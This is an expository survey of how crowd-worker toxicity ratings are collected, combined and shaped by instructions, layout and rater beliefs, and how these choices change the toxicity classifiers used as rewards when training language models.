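# Subjectivity and context in the toxicity labels used to train reward classifiers

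## What a toxicity reward is and where its labels come from

In research on online discussion, toxicity is the usual name for rude or hostile comments of the kind that drive people out of a conversation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, pick up such language from the web text they learn from, and developers have several ways of reducing it. One is a toxicity reward: a number that goes up as the model's writing becomes less toxic, and that training pushes the model to increase. The number comes from a second and usually much smaller program, a toxicity classifier, which takes any text and returns a score, normally between 0 for harmless and 1 for toxic. The simplest reward just turns the score around:

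r = 1 − score

The classifier's standards come from people, mostly paid crowd workers, who read online comments and answered a question about each. Researchers call these people raters or annotators, and each answer a rating. What the reward favours depends on those ratings and on what researchers did with them.

### From one comment to a reward

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, quote the news-site comment "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale." The first raters saw only this comment, and 36.6% of them found it toxic. This fraction is the comment's toxic share.

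A classifier needs a single target value, or label, for each comment, so someone has to combine the ratings. The label can be the share of raters who called the comment toxic, here 0.366. It can also be the majority's judgment, in which case this comment is labeled 0, not toxic, and the label doesn't record that about a third of the raters disagreed.

Training then runs through the labelled comments over and over. For each one the classifier produces a score, a formula measures how far the score is from the label, and an algorithm nudges the classifier's internal numbers so as to shrink the error. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, an early study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, used a formula called the cross-entropy. For a label y and a score p it is

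−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and for any fixed y it is smallest when p = y. Where the classifier cannot tell a group of comments apart, the best score it can give them all is the average of their labels. So the choice of label settles what the score means. A classifier that learned from toxic shares predicts what fraction of raters would object to a new text. One that learned from majority labels predicts how likely it is that most of them would, which is a different quantity, as Wulczyn and colleagues point out.

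The classifier is then used to train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task many times and receives a number, the reward, for each attempt without ever seeing a correct answer. The model gets the opening of a passage and writes two continuations. If the classifier scores their toxicity at 0.9 and 0.2, and the reward is one minus the score, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.8. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make continuations like the second slightly more probable and continuations like the first slightly less, then moves on to the next passage. The raters never see these continuations. They labeled comments, in some cases years earlier, and the classifier applies what it learned from those labels to the model's text.

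Suppose the model writes the line about Chuckie and the classifier reproduces its label exactly. The reward is 0.634 if the label is the share of raters who called the line toxic, and 1, the highest possible, if the label is the majority verdict. Xenos and colleagues also showed the line to a second group of raters, along with the parent comment it replies to: "Oh Don you are soooo predictable." Of these raters, 80% called the reply toxic, which would lower the reward to 0.2, or to 0 with a majority label. The same eight words can therefore receive a reward of 0, 0.2, 0.634 or 1, depending on whether raters saw the parent comment and how their ratings were combined. A developer who sees only the reward can't tell which choices produced it.

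### The Wikipedia ratings

Wulczyn and colleagues, at the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, started from 63 million comments posted on Wikipedia's discussion pages between 2004 and 2015. They paid workers on Crowdflower to say whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment. The options were an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party, a quoted or reported attack, another kind of attack, or none. The team had tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among raters.

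In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were judged attacks by most of their raters, too few for a classifier to learn much from. So the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. Of these, 16.9% were judged attacks, which brought the rate in the combined set of 115,737 to 11.7%. Attacks are therefore about thirteen times as common in the combined set as in the random sample, and unless someone corrects for that, a classifier trained on it will tend to score ordinary comments too high.

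At least ten raters judged each comment. Before starting, they had to pass a ten-question test, and the team dropped anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%, which removed roughly the worst 2%. Accuracy meant agreement with answers the researchers had chosen in advance, so the test also screened out, if only slightly, people who judged comments by a different standard. Agreement among the remaining raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The paper describes this as in line with other crowdsourced studies of such behaviour.

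These are ratings of personal attacks, and a comment can be unpleasant without attacking anybody. A related dataset, *Wikipedia Talk Labels: Toxicity*, covers more than 100,000 comments from the same discussion pages and records whether raters found each one toxic or healthy. Jigsaw used toxicity ratings of this kind in a public machine-learning competition. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, that release involved about 160,000 comments and 5,000 crowd workers. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue describes its labels as majority labels, 0 or 1, so the competition files alone don't show what share of raters called each comment toxic.

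### Civil Comments

The larger source is Civil Comments, an archive of news-site comments from a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released 1.8 million of these comments with toxicity ratings. They built the set to test classifiers for bias against particular groups, but developers have since trained classifiers on it too. Their paper defines toxicity as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation", a definition that most later work repeats.

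Raters labelled comments as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reproduces the explanations that accompanied these options. They define a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion, and a very toxic comment as very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful and very likely to make you leave. These definitions combine a judgement of the comment's manner with one of its likely effect on "you", the rater, whereas the public definition refers to "someone". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) states that raters could call a comment toxic for either its rudeness or its likely effect, but the text printed in *"You" Is Not Toxic* requires both. The two papers may be describing different versions of the instructions.

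The released toxicity value is the fraction of a comment's raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic". Those two ratings therefore count equally, and "hard to say" counts the same as "not toxic". By the majority label, 8% of the comments are toxic.

Published accounts differ on how many raters labeled each comment. The dataset's own paper mentions "high rating redundancy" but gives no figure. Xenos and colleagues write that ten annotators rated each post. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, say up to ten, with more for selected comments. Yue and Vance used the rater counts in the released files. Among the 1.25 million comments they could place in reply threads, the median is four raters, and 66% of comments have exactly four. Their figure is the most reliable because it comes from the data itself. A minority of comments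 had far more raters. Ten raters can only produce toxic shares in steps of 10%, and four in steps of 25%, so the specimen comment's share of 36.6% must have come from a larger group, of about thirty.

The number of raters can change a comment's label. Suppose 36.6% of a very large crowd would call the Chuckie line toxic, and raters are drawn from that crowd at random. With ten raters, at least half will call it toxic in about 28% of draws. With four, that rises to about 47%, partly because two votes are already half. Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic when the share reaches 0.5. For a contested comment with four raters, the majority label is therefore not far from a coin toss, and depends as much on which raters happened to be working that day as on the comment.

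Xenos and colleagues agree with Yue and Vance that the raters saw each comment by itself, without its parent comment. Most comments in the threads that Yue and Vance rebuilt are replies (980,520 of 1,251,487), so the raters were mostly judging replies without seeing what they answered.

### Perspective and Detoxify

Most people who wanted a toxicity score didn't train their own classifier but used Perspective, a free online service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scored text for toxicity from 0 to 1 and also scored narrower attributes such as insult and threat. Perspective grew out of the Wikipedia collaboration. Borkan and colleagues had Civil Comments rated under Perspective's published guidelines, so that dataset is the best public view of the kind of judgement behind the service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that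 use or study it. In 61 of them, researchers used it to grade or probe language models, and in 29 they used it to filter training text for such models.

Two properties of Perspective would matter if its score were used as a reward. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection of texts, half of them toxic. So, unlike the score of a classifier fitted to the share of raters who called each text toxic, a Perspective score of 0.2 does not mean that one reader in five would object. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the score does not correspond to agreement among raters or to how severe or common the toxicity is. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so anything a model wrote after that point would not affect its reward.

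Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI capabilities have advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It accepted usage requests only until February and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. That archive will help people recheck old results, but it can't serve as a reward, because a reward has to score new text written by the model. For that, developers need a classifier they can run themselves or a language model that rates the text.

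The most used open classifier is Detoxify, which the company Unitary published in 2020. Anyone can download it and keep the same version indefinitely, so no one else can change it or switch it off. However, its labels come from the same source as Perspective's. Unitary trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions: one on the Wikipedia comments, one on Civil Comments, and a multilingual one that built on both. The crowd workers' labels will therefore stay in use after Perspective shuts down. Unitary warns in the documentation that Detoxify will score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

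A good toxicity classifier gives something close to the verdict of a small panel of raters, and does so more consistently than any one member could. Yue and Vance compared several classifiers with the majority labels of Civil Comments, using Cohen's kappa, which like alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Each classifier flagged as many comments as the raters had. The original Detoxify scored 0.50, and a version trained partly on Civil Comments scored 0.71. A single rater, compared with the majority of the comment's other raters, scored 0.43. The second classifier had the advantage of training on labels from the same dataset, and the single rater was compared with a slightly different majority. But Wulczyn and colleagues had found much the same in 2016, when their classifier predicted the pooled view of ten raters about as well as three other raters did together.

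Little is known about most of the raters. The Wikipedia toxicity ratings come with some demographic data on each worker, but Hartmann and colleagues found no such documentation for the raters behind Perspective. Wulczyn and colleagues said they knew little about their 4,053 raters, and warned that these people's idea of a personal attack might differ from that of the Wikipedia editors whose comments they were judging. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) addressed this concern in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a study from Google and Jigsaw themselves, by recruiting separate groups of raters by identity and comparing their ratings. At the end of their paper, Wulczyn and colleagues asked, "Who defines the truth for the property in question?" They were thinking of moderation, but once a language model's training depends on the score, everything the model writes is affected by whose judgement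 the score represents and what exactly those people were judging.

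## Defining toxicity and instructing the raters

Instructions to raters may ask for their own opinion of a comment, or may set out a rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind descriptive and the second prescriptive.

They object that most dataset makers never choose between the two, though they don't argue that either is better. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs raters' opinions, while a platform enforcing its own content policy needs labels that follow the policy. If the instructions don't specify which is wanted, the labels neither survey opinion nor apply a standard. A reward built on such labels pushes a language model toward a standard that nobody wrote down and no identifiable group holds.

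The usual toxicity question mixes rules with the rater's own judgment. Goyal and colleagues print the template behind their ratings, which earlier work had also used. It defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". In this version rudeness alone is enough, and "a user" replaces "you", so raters predict how other people would react instead of reporting their own reaction. The definition doesn't explain what counts as "rude", so each rater has to supply a standard. One instruction does work as a rule. Raters who can't decide whether a comment is insulting should lean toward "yes" or "not sure", which tips borderline comments toward "insult" whatever the rater thinks of them.

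### Whether a definition makes raters agree

Röttger and colleagues tested the two kinds of instruction on 200 tweets on which earlier raters had split two to one. The majority had chosen "hateful" for half of the tweets. The researchers randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in Britain to three groups of 20. The opinion group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was asked to ignore what others might think. The rule group was asked to set personal feelings aside and say whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, and could open detailed guidelines with one click. The control group answered the same question as the rule group but saw only a one-sentence definition of hate speech: abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it.

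On average, two members of the opinion group gave the same answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 93.7% in the rule group. Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.20 for the opinion group and 0.78 for the rule group. The control group agreed only 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, and disagreed on much the same tweets as the opinion group. Giving the control group a short definition and asking its members to be objective made no visible difference. They apparently kept using their own judgement and reported the result as if they had applied the criteria.

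An older experiment with a real platform's definition had a similar result. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues showed 20 German tweets about refugees to 56 people. Twenty-five saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Even the researchers, who knew the published definitions well, had reached only 0.38 when they rated their own collection of tweets.

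People who saw the definition wanted Twitter to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who didn't see it. They also gave the same answer to "is this hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases. They seem to have adopted the rule they read about what Twitter bans as their own opinion of what it should ban. The study is small, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many tweets they called hate speech. Still, adding a definition to improve agreement may shift the ratings without improving agreement.

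### What each kind of instruction costs

High agreement shows that raters understood and followed a rule, but not that the rule is a good one. Raters told to mark every comment containing the letter q would agree almost perfectly. Whoever writes the rule makes value judgements in advance that raters would otherwise make themselves, such as how to treat teasing, sarcasm and reclaimed slurs. Röttger and colleagues warn that this can exclude minority views if the people who hold them don't help write the rule.

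Detailed rules let outsiders read the standard and challenge it. When raters disagree, either someone has misapplied a rule or the rules have a gap, and the rules' author can find out which. But detailed rules take time to write and learn (the guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages), and raters' own attitudes still affect their ratings. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment by Sap and colleagues (2019) in which prompting raters about a writer's dialect reduced racial bias in their ratings but did not eliminate it.

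Asking raters for their own opinions preserves the differences between people but leaves no standard to check a rating against, so a careless rating looks the same in the data as a sincere minority view. Low agreement may mean only that people disagree about the subject. The ratings also represent only the people who gave them, unless researchers recruit enough raters from a defined population, which Röttger and colleagues think takes dozens or even hundreds per text. One toxicity study they cite collected ratings from 641 people, but for 15 texts. Most of the datasets they reviewed had five or fewer raters per text.

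There is also no single neutral way to ask raters for their own view, because the phrasing of the request somewhat affects how high their ratings are. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 raters who went through an added step, meant to draw on their lived experience, with 44 who did not. The added step raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12. It also made the ratings of each item more varied, raising entropy from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2 when answers are spread evenly over four options. Both effects are modest.

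### One comment under three instructions

Suppose the instruction for the earlier comment, "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", is "Do you personally find this comment toxic?" The ratings it received when shown alone give it a label of 0.366 and a reward of 0.634.

Now suppose a developer writes a rule instead: "Mark a comment toxic if it calls someone a belittling name, however mild." "Tattle tale" is such a name, so the raters have little left to decide. If they agree as often as Röttger's rule group did, about 97% of them will give the same answer, because two people drawn from a crowd that splits 97 to 3 agree in

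0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94

of cases. The label rises to about 0.97 and the reward drops to 0.03.

Another developer writes: "Mark a comment toxic only if it contains a slur, a threat or obscene abuse. Teasing does not count." The same raters now produce a label of about 0.03, which gives a reward of 0.97, though their private opinions haven't changed.

Agreement is equally high under both rules, so a developer can't use it to choose between them. With majority labels, the opinion question and the lenient rule would both produce a 0.

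### Asking about features or asking for a verdict

Researchers can also break a rule into parts, asking whether a comment contains an insult, a threat or an obscenity, and count it as a violation if any answer is yes. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) comes close to this by telling raters to consider a comment toxic if it contains any item on a list that includes profanity, insults and threats. Taken literally, this instruction makes "That's fucking amazing! thanks for sharing" toxic. But that comment, a worked example in Goyal and colleagues' template, easily fits the template's description of a non-toxic comment as "neutral, civil, or even nice".

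Even when the features are sensible, combining raters' answers about them doesn't reproduce the verdict people give when asked directly. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 2,000 comments, using a simple forum policy based on three features. For each comment, 20 people said which features were present, without seeing the policy. Another 20 read the policy and said whether the comment broke it. The feature answers implied more violations than the direct judgements did. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for comments, and between 15 and 20 for two of the other subjects tested, school meals and dogs in apartment buildings. Only 3.5% of individual comments showed a significant difference, but with 20 raters in each group, a comment needs a gap of roughly 20 to 30 points to reach significance.

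Lack of context doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers told the people answering feature questions that the point was whether a comment was respectful, the proportion of comments with a significant difference went up, to about 10%. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they are passing judgement on somebody, because a false accusation does harm and a wrong description doesn't. (They call the feature questions "descriptive", which is not Röttger's use of the word.)

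Classifiers trained on the feature answers were also harsher, more often flagging comments that people applying the policy had allowed. Switching a small classifier to labels from direct verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature answers but using a larger model improved it by only 2.1%, though results for comments varied a good deal between models. Balagopalan and colleagues give Perspective as an example of the practice, since its labels describe comments and its users enforce rules with the scores. A toxicity reward has the same problem. Raters say that a comment is rude, and training then penalizes a model for writing such things, although nobody asked the raters whether they would endorse that penalty.

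### Screening tests and worked examples

An entrance test can impose a rule on raters even when the project asks for their opinions. Goyal and colleagues' test was longer than the one for the Wikipedia raters. It had 50 questions and a pass mark of 75%, and candidates received an explanation after each wrong answer. The recruiting company then selected the highest scorers.

A candidate who sincerely disagrees with the answer key on 13 of the 50 questions scores 74% and fails, just like one who wasn't paying attention. Candidates who pass have read an explanation for every answer they got wrong, so they know what the researchers expect. The key works as a rule that raters learn from examples, and it is harder to criticise than a written rule because few people outside the project ever see it. Goyal and colleagues recognised the problem. Because their study compared raters by identity, they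 left ambiguous comments about the relevant identity groups out of the test "to avoid asserting correct answers". On other subjects, the key still favoured candidates who shared the researchers' standard. A test using only comments that nearly everyone judges alike would catch inattention and select much less for opinion.

Worked examples in a tutorial have a similar effect. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, gave their raters a tutorial that included a tweet in which someone celebrates getting an apartment and uses the word "bitch" without attacking anyone. The tutorial classes the tweet as offensive, so raters who would not have found it offensive learn that the word is enough. All the raters read this tutorial, so it may have raised the overall rate of "offensive" ratings, but it can't account for differences between the groups the study compared.

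### Screen layout and the order of questions

Those groups differed only in the layout of the task. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 US crowd workers to five versions and, in each version, collected three ratings per tweet for 3,000 tweets. Raters said whether a tweet contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech. The table shows how often they said yes.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
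|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen gave the lowest rates for both categories, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout, since it takes the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories side by side may have made them stricter about the distinction. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise, the hate speech rate was 46.6% when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

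The majority labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts, with an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. That figure exaggerates the effect of layout, because each majority comes from just three raters, and each layout had different raters. No layout was repeated with new raters, so it is unclear how much the labels would have changed from switching raters alone. The overall rates are much more reliable because they are based on about 9,000 ratings per layout.

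Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on the ratings from each layout. For offensive language, those trained on single-screen ratings did worst on a test set that pooled all five layouts. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 0.772, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the rest. But classifiers did no better on ratings from their own layout than on ratings from the others. So layout affects a classifier, though less than a change of rule like the one imagined for the Chuckie comment would. Goyal and colleagues' template may have a similar effect, since raters answer questions about swearing, insults, threats and identity before the one about toxicity.

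The order in which raters see comments can also affect their ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three crowdsourced datasets that ratings depended partly on the item just before. A rater quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. The same paper lists hate speech and offensive language among the tasks with known order effects, citing Beck and colleagues (2024). The Estonian project gave each rater a separate random order, which spreads the effect over different texts, so averaging over raters reduces it. If all raters see the same order, the effect falls on the same comments for each of them, and adding raters doesn't reduce it.

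### Written policies for AI raters

With human raters, a new rule means new guidelines and another round of rating. A developer who uses a language model as the rater can put the policy in the prompt and edit it at will, as *Case as Judge* (2026) explains. The instructions still matter at least as much. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), more detailed policy text raised average accuracy, but prompts that looked equivalent and performed about equally well overall gave different decisions on the same items. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that such prompts are too unstable to rely on by themselves. Wording meant for human raters can also be reused without being re-examined. Yue and Vance gave their AI raters the same question as the crowd workers, including whether a comment is likely to "make you leave a discussion", although the model isn't taking part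 in a discussion.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow the definition they are given. Three models labelled 600 random Civil Comments under four published definitions of hate speech. Swapping one definition for another changed between 2.9% and 5.0% of the labels on average, depending on the model, while rewording a definition changed 1.4% to 2.2%. These percentages are small because hate speech is rare in the sample, and no model found it in more than 3.3% of the comments. The effect of changing the definition is large relative to the number of comments flagged. For example, Gemma 4 31B labelled about 2 of the 600 comments as hate speech under one definition and about 17 under another.

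Layout affects AI raters as well, and more than it affects people. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave Kern's 3,000 tweets to seven language models in 12 task designs, always with the same definitions. When a model repeated the same task, its labels nearly matched its earlier ones, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the design changed, agreement fell to 0.76. Across comparable designs, the models' rate of hate speech labels varied 1.9 times as much as the human rate had across the five layouts. Asking both questions together lowered the human rate of "offensive" ratings by 6 percentage points but raised the models' rate by 2.7, so a pilot with human raters won't reveal how a design affects a model. Reiter and colleagues trained no classifiers on these labels, so nobody knows yet how much of the variation would reach a reward.

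A developer can at least check easily whether the policy affects the labels by having the model label a sample of comments under the policy, a paraphrase of it, and a rival definition. If the rival definition changes barely more labels than the paraphrase does, Mamaev and colleagues take this to mean that the model is probably relying on the notion of hate speech, or toxicity, that it learned in training.

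## Choosing the raters: identity and beliefs

Human raters also differ in what they consider toxic. When the instructions ask for an opinion or leave a word like "rude" undefined, the labels may depend on which people the developer recruits.

### Beliefs and three kinds of post

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two US studies of how much raters' beliefs affect their ratings. In the first, 641 crowd workers rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black ("Where is white history month?"). Five were in African American English (AAE), a group of rule-governed varieties of US English common among, but not limited to, Black speakers. The last five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Workers rated how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The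 researchers gave no definitions because they wanted the workers' opinions. The answers to the first two questions were closely correlated, so the researchers averaged them into one offensiveness score.

The workers then answered questions about seven attitudes. The researchers measured racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, an established questionnaire with statements such as "Racial minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights". It measures resentment and denial of inequality more than open hostility, and most participants scored low on it. Other scales covered the belief that hate speech harms minorities, the belief that people should be free to say offensive things, traditionalism (obedience, self-discipline, respect for elders and customs), and language purism (belief in proper English and dislike of mistakes). The last two scales measured empathy and altruism,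 though the altruism items concern equality and social justice, which makes them close to political questions.

The table shows how each attitude correlated with workers' offensiveness ratings for each kind of post. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none. A dash marks an association too weak to distinguish from chance.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts | Swearing |
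|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | – | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.15 | – | 0.11 |

A correlation of −0.51 means that this scale accounts for about a quarter (0.51²) of the variation between raters in how offensive they found the five anti-Black posts. That is a lot for a short questionnaire, but some of it is nearly guaranteed because the scale and the posts express similar views. One item on the scale states that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, and one of the posts calls anti-Black racism no big deal. People who agree with that item are unlikely to be offended by that post. Racist beliefs also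 correlated at 0.70 with conservatism and at −0.71 with the belief that hate speech does harm, so the rows of the table mostly reflect the same division among the raters.

Raters' race mattered much less than their beliefs. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. In a pool that was 13% Black, that gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10 between race and rating.

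For the AAE posts, no trait predicted offensiveness ratings. Raters with more racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as more racist, but the correlation was tiny (0.09). The researchers had expected white raters to find AAE more offensive than Black raters did, but the difference was not significant (0.14 standard deviations). With only about 80 Black raters and five posts, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

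Conservative raters were more lenient than liberals towards the anti-Black posts and harsher towards swearing. Neither group is simply stricter, so changing the mix of raters changes how texts rank against each other as well as the overall level of the labels. Suppose 80% of liberals and 50% of conservatives would call a certain anti-Black post toxic, while 20% of liberals and 40% of conservatives would say so of a harmless post with swearing in it. (The figures are invented, but the directions match the study.) If the label is the toxic share and the reward is one minus the label, the two pools below give these rewards:

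| Rater pool | Anti-Black post | Swearing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% liberal, 30% conservative | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 30% liberal, 70% conservative | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

With the second pool, replacing the bigotry with the swearing raises a language model's reward barely half as much. A developer can't correct for this by making the whole reward stricter or more lenient, because one reward is too high and the other too low. Real pools do lean one way. Sap and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers, they note, tend to be white and liberal. Despite a special effort to attract Black and conservative workers, 59% of their raters were liberal.

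### More posts, fewer raters

Fifteen hand-picked posts don't represent an ordinary dataset well, so the second study had 173 raters label 571 posts from existing collections. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. Raters answered one question about each of their attitudes instead of a full scale. An automatic detector picked out the AAE posts, and this time both the AAE and the anti-Black posts could include swearing or slurs.

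Raters with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive, though the association with conservatism was no longer significant. Conservative and traditionalist raters now found AAE posts more offensive, with coefficients of about 0.14 for each, while the association with racist beliefs narrowly missed significance. These coefficients come from a different statistical model and can't be compared directly with the correlations above. Swearing and slurs may explain the change in the AAE results, since the AAE posts in the first study had neither. Conservative raters gave clearly higher racism ratings to posts containing a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed. This time Black and white raters did not differ significantly on any kind of post, including the anti-Black ones.

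Sap and colleagues then examined whose ratings Perspective's scores resembled. They collected scores for the 571 posts in October 2021 and split the raters at the average of each attitude scale. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people above average in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people below average. Sap and colleagues suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as people with more racist beliefs do.

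The comparison is too weak to support that. Its p-value is 0.056, so a gap this large would appear about once in 18 tries even if the two groups were alike, and it is one of 80 comparisons in the same analysis. It also uses ratings of racism. For ratings of offensiveness, which are closer to what Perspective was built to predict, the two groups' correlations did not differ significantly. Both correlations are low, and the lower one may have a simple explanation. If people low in racist beliefs rated nearly all the anti-Black posts as very racist, their ratings would vary too little to correlate strongly with Perspective's scores. Some of the other 79 comparisons were significant, the largest being that Perspective's scores for AAE posts followed women's racism ratings more closely than men's. But the researchers call the exercise "merely a pilot study", and it can't show whose beliefs Perspective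 reproduced.

### Pools recruited by identity

Goyal and colleagues sorted raters by identity and did not measure their beliefs. They had a contractor recruit what they call specialised rater pools, one of African American raters and one of LGBTQ raters. A control pool contained people who were neither. All the raters were between 18 and 35 and lived in the United States. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest were chosen without regard to either group.

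Overall, the pools were about equally strict. The odds of the control pool giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.986 times those of the African American pool. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would mean the control pool called 9.6% toxic. The difference between the control and LGBTQ pools is statistically significant only because there are 382,500 ratings, and the difference between the control and African American pools isn't significant. The largest gap was over threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American pool.

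Pools with similar average ratings can still disagree about particular comments. Raters chose from "not toxic" (1), "unsure" (0), "toxic" (−1) and "very toxic" (−2). The African American pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did so on 12.5%. Four of the five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, but none of the five LGBTQ raters did. All five control raters, but none of the African American raters, marked as toxic a sarcastic remark that somebody was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist".

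### How much of the difference is chance

Two pools of five people will often differ even if both come from the same population. If everybody answers either "toxic" or "not toxic", and those answers are two points apart, the pools' means differ by at least a point whenever one pool has at least three more "toxic" votes than the other. This happens in 11% of random draws for a comment that half the population finds toxic, about 8% if 30% find it toxic, and 1% if 10% do. The rates go up when some raters use "very toxic". If half of the "toxic" votes on an evenly divided comment were "very toxic", the pools would differ by at least a point in roughly a quarter of draws.

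The 12% figure means little without knowing what two random pools would have produced on the same comments, which Goyal and colleagues don't report. Their examples could also be due to chance. If only a tenth of the 25,500 comments divided raters evenly, chance alone would produce about five on which everyone in one pool voted "toxic" and no one in the other did.

The researchers also point out that 71% of the comments with large gaps mention an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which the pools' means were equal. But they had chosen two-thirds of the comments in the sample because they mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is close to what a random selection from it would give. Comments that mention an identity may also divide people of every background, in which case they would show larger gaps between random pools too.

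The direction of the large gaps suggests a real difference between the pools. If these gaps were all due to chance, each pool would be stricter about equally often. In 7.2% of cases the gap was large and the control pool's mean was on the toxic side, compared with 4.5% for the African American pool. (The paper's description of these percentages is unclear, but they add up only if they are shares of all 25,500 comments.) When the control pool is compared with the LGBTQ pool, the figures are 6.6% and 5.3%. Randomly dividing the ratings would not produce such a lopsided result, though a few unusually strict people in the control pool could.

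*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that deals with both problems. The researcher leaves each rater's answers as they are, shuffles the identity labels among the raters, and measures the difference between the resulting groups. After many shuffles, the researcher counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. Because each rater's answers stay together, the shuffles show how much one strict rater can affect the difference. Goyal and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so anyone could try this test on the 12%.

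In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) collected five ratings per post from each of five English-speaking countries: Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. They compared the countries' majority labels for 1,580 posts and found that two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average. As a baseline, they drew random groups of five from the 25 ratings of each post, ignoring nationality, and these groups agreed on 81%.

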